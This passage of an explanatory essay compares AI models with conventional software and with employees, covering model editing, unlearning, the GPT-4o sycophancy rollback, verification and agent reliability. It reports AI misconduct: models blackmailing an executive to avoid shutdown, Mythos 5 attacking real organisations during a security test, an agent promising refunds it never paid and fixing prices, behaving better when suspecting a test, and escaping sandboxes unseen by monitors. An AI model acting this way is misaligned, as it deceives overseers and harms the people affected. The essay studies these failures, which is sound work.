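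Researchers could test whether today's models take shortcuts because they misunderstand what the user wants or despite understanding it. They could describe a shortcut to a model and ask whether the user would accept it, then give a fresh copy of the model the same task with the shortcut available. If the model mostly takes shortcuts it wrongly judged acceptable, a better understanding of what users want should help. If it takes shortcuts it said the user would reject, the problem is its motives or habits, and explaining the request more carefully is unlikely to fix it.

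## Software bugs: whether a model's faults can be found and fixed

When a chatbot flatters its users or an agent deletes a company's database, many people call it a bug and expect a patch. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists beliefs that people have picked up from decades of ordinary software. It argues that these are sensible for ordinary programs and misleading for AI. Applied to a model, they give four predictions:

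- A fault has a location, and a skilled person can find it by reading the code.
- The same input produces the same failure every time.
- Once someone fixes the fault, it stays fixed.
- Testing steadily removes the faults that remain.

Comparing AI to a tool rests on similar beliefs. In the podcast interview where Ajeya Cotra mentioned the chimpanzee, the host, Rob Wiblin, described people who see AI as a designed tool, like Google Maps, and don't expect it to start acting bizarrely by itself, since our tools never have. Cotra answered that someone thought about what Google Maps should look like and then wrote code to make it so, but that nobody produces AI systems this way.

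### Written code and trained weights

If a map program sends drivers the wrong way down a street, an engineer can look up the record for that street and the lines of code that read it. Somebody wrote each line for a purpose, usually using names that describe what its parts do. A network's weights have no names, and each may contribute to thousands of unrelated answers.

People write the program that trains a network, and that program can have bugs. But even a training program that works perfectly can produce a model that lies. *AI Is Not Software* illustrates the distinction with a meeting, which can take place on computers without being a program. The meeting has no code to edit, so anyone who wants a different outcome has to persuade the people in it.

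*Why your boss isn't worried about AI* traces most bad behaviour to the training data, which nobody can check by reading. FineWeb, a popular collection of web text, contains about 11 trillion words and would take one person about 85,000 years to read. The essay concludes that developers can only guess which data caused a fault. This is slightly overstated, since OpenAI traced its models' talk of goblins partly to a reward used in training one personality. But OpenAI found that cause in the training setup, and could not have found it directly by reading the weights.

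### Where a fault is

The best evidence that a fault can be located comes from model editing, which changes a few weights to alter one fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave a model phrases such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its internal activity for the name, so that it no longer produced "Seattle". They then restored the original activity one layer and one word at a time. Restoring the activity in certain middle layers at the end of the name did most to bring the answer back. By changing a single table of weights in such a layer, they could make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

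In simplified form, the edit to a table of weights *W* is

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) × *k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

Here *k* is the list of numbers that represents the Eiffel Tower, *Wk* is what the layer currently retrieves for it, and *v* is what it should retrieve. Any other subject whose list *k*′ overlaps with *k* also receives a fraction of the correction, equal to (*k* · *k*′) / (*k* · *k*). If that fraction is 0.2 for another landmark, the edit also applies a fifth of the move to Rome to that landmark. The full method reduces this interference but can't rule it out.

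*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) then found that tracing a fact to a layer was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Editing often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. A programmer who fixed a bug by changing an apparently unrelated line would suspect that she hadn't understood the bug, and the same caution applies to a successful edit of a model. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that edits often failed to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still recommend seeing it on a walk through Paris.

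Traits such as sycophancy are harder to locate in a model than facts. Feature steering, which turns a feature up or down while the model runs, gives researchers some control over them, as with the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. But features often affect more than their labels suggest. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) found that steering a feature related to awareness of gender bias also changed the model's scores for age bias. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged and must be applied each time the model runs, so it is more a workaround than a repair.

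The prediction that a fault has a location has partly held. Researchers can sometimes find a component that strongly influences a behaviour, but they can rarely show that the fault is only there.

### Reproducing a failure

A programmer who receives a bug report first tries to reproduce the bug. With a chatbot this often doesn't work, because the software normally picks each piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities. Switching off the random choice should make the bug reproducible, since the rest of the computation is arithmetic.

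A language model can give different answers to the same question even with random sampling turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times under this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Servers process requests in groups, and the group's size can change the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding and can change the answer. When the researchers rewrote the code to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical.

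Developers can make a model's failure repeatable if they control the server and accept slower answers. This helps less than with ordinary software, because they may learn little about similar inputs from one repeatable failure. Adding a question mark to a prompt can change the answer, according to *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*. An engineer who knows that a program fails on 29 February can usually work out which other dates will cause trouble, but a developer with one bad answer from a model has to test similar prompts to see which also fail.

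### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a fault in a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and completed the rollout the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

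The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without a mistake in any single part. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while on users' clicks they score 0.5 and 0.9.

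| Weight on main signal | Weight on clicks | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Both signals measure what they are supposed to, and only the balance between them has changed. Reinforcement learning would favour honesty in the first case and flattery in the second.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

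The problem was clear by Sunday. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and said behaviour problems could now block a release even when the numbers looked good.

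In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025) compared this account to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". Much of OpenAI's response was ordinary software practice, but the company removed the sycophancy by replacing all the weights with an older set, not by finding the fault in the weights and correcting it. This rollback didn't require knowing the cause, and it presumably gave up the update's improvements too. OpenAI's explanation of the cause was an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment in which the company retrained the model without the new reward to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

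### Whether a fix lasts

Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't remove a fault that was there from the start, so developers have to train it away. In an ordinary program, fixing one function usually doesn't affect the others, but further training adjusts weights that all of a model's behaviour depends on. In research on emergent misalignment, for example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

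Unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested whether the knowledge is really gone by retraining models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then asking about others that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on these, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

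*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che and colleagues, 2025) found that the best unlearning methods could be undone within 16 steps of further training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding a model's weights, which people do to save memory, can also undo unlearning without any further training. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, unlearned models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after coarse rounding. Such methods change each weight very little, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.3.

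Keeping knowledge out of a model works better than trying to suppress it with later training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models protected by later training could withstand. They could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering protects less when a model can search the web.

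Training in good behaviour has similar weaknesses. Ji and colleagues' experiments on elasticity showed that further training can quickly reverse it, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can leave bad behaviour that still appears when a trigger is present. The prediction that fixes last has therefore failed for models that people keep training, which includes any model whose weights are public. The prediction holds up better for a company's own model, whose weights don't change after release. Even there, the fix covers only the situations the company thought to test, and the next version needs testing again.

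### Whether testing removes the rest

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 typical conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, the model would give dangerous advice in 5,000 conversations every week.

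Ordinary software also has rare failures, but programmers can often group its possible inputs into a few types and test each type. Nobody knows how to divide up all possible conversations this way. Testers can find many more failures by searching for them deliberately than by sampling at random, but if they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

The prediction that a model's faults can be found and fixed has held in part. Testing and retraining do reduce failures overall, and sandbox violations fell sharply between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. But an ordinary program generally does the same thing for a tester as for a customer, while Mythos 5.2 often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. A low failure rate in tests is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a program.

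### Useful patterns that look like bugs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) claimed that some faults may be hard to remove because they come from something that helps the network. In that study, a network trained on altered photographs with apparently wrong labels learned to recognise ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful pattern as one that goes with the right answer on average. Let *y* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let *f*(*x*) be how strongly a pattern in picture *x* points to "dog". The pattern is useful if

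average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

A pattern is robust if its average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each picture. Suppose ear shape averages 0.5 and an attacker can lower that by 0.1, while a fine texture averages 0.4 and an attacker can lower that by 0.6. Under attack, ear shape still averages 0.4, but the texture averages −0.2, so it tends to point to the wrong animal. Training only for accuracy rewards a network for using both patterns, because both help with ordinary pictures.

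In the experiment that reached 63%, the researchers chose the wrong labels at random. In a stricter version, they gave every picture of one class the label of the next class on the list. A network that relied on the shapes people see would learn to be wrong every time. The network trained on these labels still classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, which those shapes can't explain.

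Later work narrowed the claim but did not overturn it. In a discussion of the paper in the journal *Distill* the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the fragile patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. That suggests the patterns are partly shortcuts for one kind of task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed that the cause is networks storing more features than they have room to keep separate, which lets an attacker change one feature by changing many others that overlap with it. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of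 overlap changed how easily an attack succeeded.

On either explanation, there is no faulty line of code to delete. Developers can make a network more robust by training it on adversarial examples, but this usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures, because it can no longer use some patterns that were helping it. A programmer who fixes a crash doesn't normally expect the rest of the program to get worse.

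### Ordinary bugs around the model

A chatbot also depends on ordinary software, where the analogy is correct. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the cause was three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change made it worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%. Another, a configuration error, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in the code that picks out the most probable next pieces of text, and it sometimes dropped the most probable one.

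Each of these bugs was in a specific place, and engineers fixed them all without retraining anything. They corrected the routing, reversed the configuration change and replaced the faulty selection method. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) also describes new tests to catch similar problems. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), records the incident from investigation to resolution on 17 September.

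Even so, the faults were harder to find and fix than the popular idea of a bug suggests. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports Anthropic's admission that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The symptoms differed between types of hardware, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. In the case of the selection bug, engineers had put a workaround in place in December 2024. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and its removal exposed a deeper fault. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* concedes that its picture of software does not hold for large systems with many interacting parts.

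A server fault and a change in the model look the same to users, because both make the answers worse. Anyone investigating a complaint should therefore rule out server faults first, since engineers know how to fix those.

### Proofs for programs and for networks

Programmers can sometimes prove that a certain kind of bug can't occur in ordinary software, rather than only testing for it. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

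The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The project turned what these tests checked into mathematical statements about every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and they don't exclude other kinds of bug. They don't depend on trusting Claude, because a small, trusted program checked every proof.

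No comparable guarantee exists for a large language model, although a network is also just a calculation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem as showing that

for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has property ψ

A fast way to attempt this is to work out the range of values each part of the network can take. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use a small example to show why these ranges become too wide. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, each of which lies between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these two results. Because *x*₂ cancels out, the total is 2*x*₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but adding the two ranges gives −4 to 4. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the ranges are too wide to be useful.

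Better methods keep track of how the values depend on each other, or split the problem into cases. In many networks each unit is either on or off, and a verifier can examine both possibilities. Twenty undecided units give about a million combinations, and 300 give more than 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can discard many combinations at once, but the general problem is NP-complete for common networks, so most researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast in every case.

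Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call network verification an open problem. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. One benchmark used vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to images, but its proposers had made them shallow and narrow, with fewer than 80,000 weights each. For these, the tools had to prove only that changing each number in a small image by at most 1/255 would not change the network's answer.

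The other obstacle is stating what to prove, and faster computers would not remove it. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, a guide to the limits of one verification language, Hillel Wayne (2026) points out that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". "The program never crashes" is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for "the assistant never encourages a delusion" that covers every conversation.

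One line of research tries to base proofs on an understanding of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list, and proved lower limits on their accuracy. One can always prove such a limit by running the network on every possible input, but that takes 16.8 million runs for four numbers between 0 and 63, and would take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network gets its answers, and Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. Their main difficulty was that small errors with no pattern added up from one part of the network to the next. Gross and Agrawal later worked on the proofs for the 123 libraries.

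Until such methods work on large networks, developers can get stronger guarantees about the software around a model than about the model itself. A proof that a sandbox blocks all outside connections would hold whatever the model inside did, if the proof's assumptions about the hardware and operating system were correct.

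## Employees: delegation, trust and reliability

Employers can't prove that a new recruit will be reliable, just as developers can't prove it of a model. They check references, start the recruit on small jobs and allow more access as good results come in. AI companies increasingly describe their models as employees. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work there, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that models would become "drop-in remote workers". People who worry about these systems call them potential insider threats, like staff who use their access to harm the organisation.

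### What an employer can't see

Economists study employment with the principal-agent model. An employer (the principal) pays an employee (the agent) to do a job, but the employee may have other aims, and the employer sees only part of what the employee does. Employers respond with pay, monitoring and the threat of a bad reference.

A simplified version of a model from Shapiro and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984) shows how these work together. Suppose the employer catches and dismisses a worker who slacks off with probability *q*. Working hard is then worthwhile if

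*q* × (*w* − *b*) ≥ *e*

where *w* is the wage, *b* is what the worker would get after dismissal, and *e* is what the extra effort costs him. If the job pays $200 a day, he could get $120 elsewhere and the effort is worth $20 to him, the employer has to catch slacking at least a quarter of the time. If he could get $200 elsewhere, dismissal costs him nothing and no amount of monitoring will make him work.

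Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) tested pay and monitoring together in *Incentives Work*. Teachers in rural Indian schools took time-stamped photographs of their classes at the start and end of each day, and their pay depended on their own attendance. They were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% in other schools.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this branch of economics to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Neither a contract nor a reward covers every situation. Employment works anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that AI would need something similar. The agent that cancelled strangers' gym bookings lacked this kind of unwritten rule.

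People who compare a neural network to an employee also expect of it what they expect of colleagues. They expect someone who does difficult work well to manage easier work, and someone with a good record in one job to do well in the next. They expect more misconduct when interests conflict and nobody is watching.

### Uneven skill

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a rare attempt to measure how agents perform when a company gives them real work. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that the share its agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

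OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, which could explain some of this improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). A manager who learns what a new employee is good at will assign more of it, and the employee's success rate will rise even if his skills don't.

Agents did worse on longer tasks, as employees would, but the kind of task seems to have mattered more. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, though differences in task length may explain part of that gap. People also have specialities, but a model's weak spots, such as the miscounted coffee mugs, are harder to guess than a person's.

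Most employees who succeeded at only 46% of their tasks would be dismissed, but delegating to an agent with that success rate can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. Delegating then takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours on average, including the time to redo the failures. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 3.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task alone. So the value of an unreliable worker depends heavily on how easy it is to recognise bad work. This calculation assumes that checking catches every failure.

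OpenAI's own researchers seem to think agents are worth having despite their flaws. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and respondents presumably assumed they would stay on the team themselves.

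Agents did worse in an older test on freelance work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, for *Remote Labor Index*. The median project had taken a person about 11.5 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failed attempts were incomplete, poorly made or in files that wouldn't open.

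A few months earlier, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but this was a very poor predictor of whether AI could do ordinary paid work. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the 2.5% figure does not show what they can do now.

The prediction that skill at hard tasks carries over to easier ones has held in part. It holds fairly well when the tasks are similar and differ mainly in length, but poorly across different kinds of work. A track record also applies only to one version of a model. After an update, the customer in effect has a new worker with the old name, as ChatGPT's users discovered when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter them.

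### Blackmail at a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several developers would act like disloyal insiders. In the main experiment, a model managed email at an invented company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails it read showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

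The control conditions are more informative than these rates. No model blackmailed anyone when its goals didn't conflict with the company's and it faced no threat of replacement. Either a conflict or a threat was enough to produce blackmail. This roughly fits the principal-agent model, which predicts misconduct when interests diverge. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it.

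Critics objected that the story was too contrived to show much. The researchers had deliberately removed the honest ways for the model to achieve its goal, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the emails made the model's expected role almost explicit. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming AI in general to 1970s claims that apes had learned language. They thought both fields used too few controls and relied too much on anecdotes and on describing behaviour in human terms. The complaint about controls applies less to this study than to many others, but nobody has put human employees through the same scenario, so there is no human rate to compare with the 96%. Anthropic reported that it knew of no case of a model behaving this way in real use.

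Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in the test. By then the scenario was famous and Anthropic was training its models to handle ethical conflicts, so this is weak evidence of how the models would behave when faced with temptations nobody has written about.

### Harm in the course of an assignment

A less artificial case came in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's computer security skills. The model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting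 incident* (2026). In one of these runs, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means compromising something the targets rely on, such as software they install.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the task in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

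This comes close to testing whether a genie misunderstands a wish or ignores its limits. For Mythos 5, simple misunderstanding seems not to have been the whole cause. But the direct question may itself have made the model reconsider, as with o3's answers about its cheating.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and three others to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These causes are unlike the motives usually associated with insiders, which are grievance and money. A closer parallel is the American bank Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. But those employees feared losing their jobs, which was not a risk for Mythos 5.

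The prediction that models with access will sometimes harm people or organisations has partly held up. The blackmail experiments support the comparison to insiders, but the incident outside the laboratory looks more like excessive zeal. Companies that look only for signs of disloyalty could therefore miss similar incidents.

### Running a shop

Most tests of a model's conduct end within a few hours, but in the spring of 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

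According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model's shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and it gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When someone pointed out the problem with the discounts, it announced a plan to end them but was offering them again within days. It also briefly claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which fits the idea that an assistant's character comes from human characters.

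A second trial later that year used newer Claude models and went much better. Anthropic attributed most of the improvement to better tools and to procedures such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It had also added a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper, but this helped much less because the chief executive approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had their own machine, talked the agents into giving away much of the stock.

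The employee analogy is a sensible guide here, since checklists also help an inexperienced shopkeeper who is too eager to please. But better business skills don't guarantee better conduct. Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business, where it tells models to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended the simulated year with a record balance of about $8,000, partly by promising refunds it didn't pay and fixing prices with its competitors. It also showed signs of knowing that the business wasn't real, so it's hard to say whether it would have been more honest in a real shop.

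### Drifting from the assignment

An employee may also lose sight of the original aim without any conflict or temptation. In 2025 Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this in four models that managed a simulated investment fund. The goal might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, while simulated emails and news articles pressed for profit. The score was

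drift = share of the budget that follows the goal without pressure − share that follows it under pressure

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2.

With the roles reversed, so that profit was the goal and emissions the distraction, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the goal. The two more capable models drifted most. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. The emails caused more drift when they appealed to helpfulness, for example towards pension funds, than when they bluntly demanded a change.

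Another version resembles an employee on a temporary assignment. The agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then return to its original goal. It did worse the longer it had spent on profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 simulations, but in the hardest setting, after 64 quarters, it often failed to sell those it already held.

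To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the temporary assignment with filler text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so it wasn't caused only by the original instruction being too far back in the text. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, the models increasingly failed to return to the goal, apparently because they were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. They treat this as suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

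The prediction of drift has held in part for these models, which date from 2024. The best of them already kept to its goal for most of a very long task. The likely cause of the drift resembles human habit, but it is easier to remedy in a model, because a manager can't erase an employee's memory of doing the wrong job. When the researchers cleared the record of earlier trades and kept the original instructions, longer assignments no longer led to more drift.

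### Behaviour under inspection

People often do better work when an inspector is present. The physician Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) compared patients admitted to American hospitals during unannounced inspections with patients admitted in the weeks around them. The 30-day death rate was 7.03% for patients admitted during inspections and 7.21% for the others. The difference is small, but the staff already had strong reasons to do their best.

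The employee analogy therefore predicts that models will behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because the model might have been looking for an excuse for what it did.

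Newer models much more often consider whether they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK's AISI reported that in 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure includes any runs in which the model dismissed the possibility.

In Anthropic's stricter measure, an AI judge uses the model's internal activity to decide whether suspicion of a test influenced an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this happened in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

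That missing information could change what a safety test result means. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of all test runs. If it suspects a test in only 20% of its real work, it will misbehave in 4% of that work, 20 times as often.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly on the grounds that they were simulated, whereas an employee would hardly ever doubt that the customers exist. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The prediction that models act differently when they suspect a test has partly held. It fits some results well, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how large the effect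 is in current models.

Continuous monitoring would avoid some of this difficulty, because models would have no unwatched periods in which to behave differently, but it has become less effective. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. In the economists' formula, *q* has fallen for simple misconduct but remains high for elaborate misconduct.

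### Pay, dismissal and retraining

The other part of the formula, *w* − *b*, has no clear equivalent for a model. A model earns no wage, so it loses nothing that we know of when it is dismissed. In the blackmail experiment, the threat of replacement made behaviour worse. Reputation disciplines the company that sells a model, but not the model itself. An employer can share the blame with a dishonest employee, but no court can punish an AI agent. When agents escaped from testing environments, California sued OpenAI, according to EconoTimes.

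Reward in reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so the rewarded behaviour usually continues after the rewards end, whereas pay gives an employee a reason to work, and he may stop when it ends. The comparison with pay fits better if a model has learned to seek reward, since it may then behave well only where its behaviour seems likely to be graded.

Developers can also retrain a model whose behavior they don't like, which no employer can do to an employee, though the retraining may only teach the model to avoid detection. But most businesses that use a model can't retrain it deeply. They are more like clients of a staffing agency, who can complain to the agency or ask for a different worker.

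Models also depend on written notes for memory, unlike employees. Much of an experienced employee's value comes from thousands of small corrections that nobody wrote down. Companies that delegate to models have to record more of these corrections, which may be why procedures helped the shop so much.

### Why another copy is a poor reviewer

Companies often have a second person check work to catch the first person's mistakes. Suppose a worker makes a serious mistake in 10% of tasks, and a reviewer misses 10% of mistakes. If their errors are independent, 1% of tasks go out with a serious mistake, and a second reviewer of the same quality reduces that to 0.1%.

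Now suppose the worker and the reviewers are copies of one model, and that 80% of its mistakes come from something it has misunderstood. Every copy shares the misunderstanding, so no copy notices those mistakes. Only the other 20% are slips that a fresh look can catch. With *n* reviewers, the share of tasks that go out with a mistake is

10% × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1ⁿ)

| Reviewers | Independent failures | Copies of one model |
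|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 1% | 8.2% |
| Two | 0.1% | 8.02% |
| Ten | practically 0% | 8% |

A hundred copies would still leave 8%. They would all approve the work, which a manager could easily mistake for strong evidence that it was right. The 80% is invented, and the real figure will vary by task. It should be low for typing errors and high for misunderstandings of what the customer wants. The chief executive in the shop trial may be an example of a shared mistake, since both agents were Claude models and both were too generous.

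Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people found the same parts of the problem difficult. So a second person reduces errors by less than multiplying the two error rates suggests, but by much more than a copy would.

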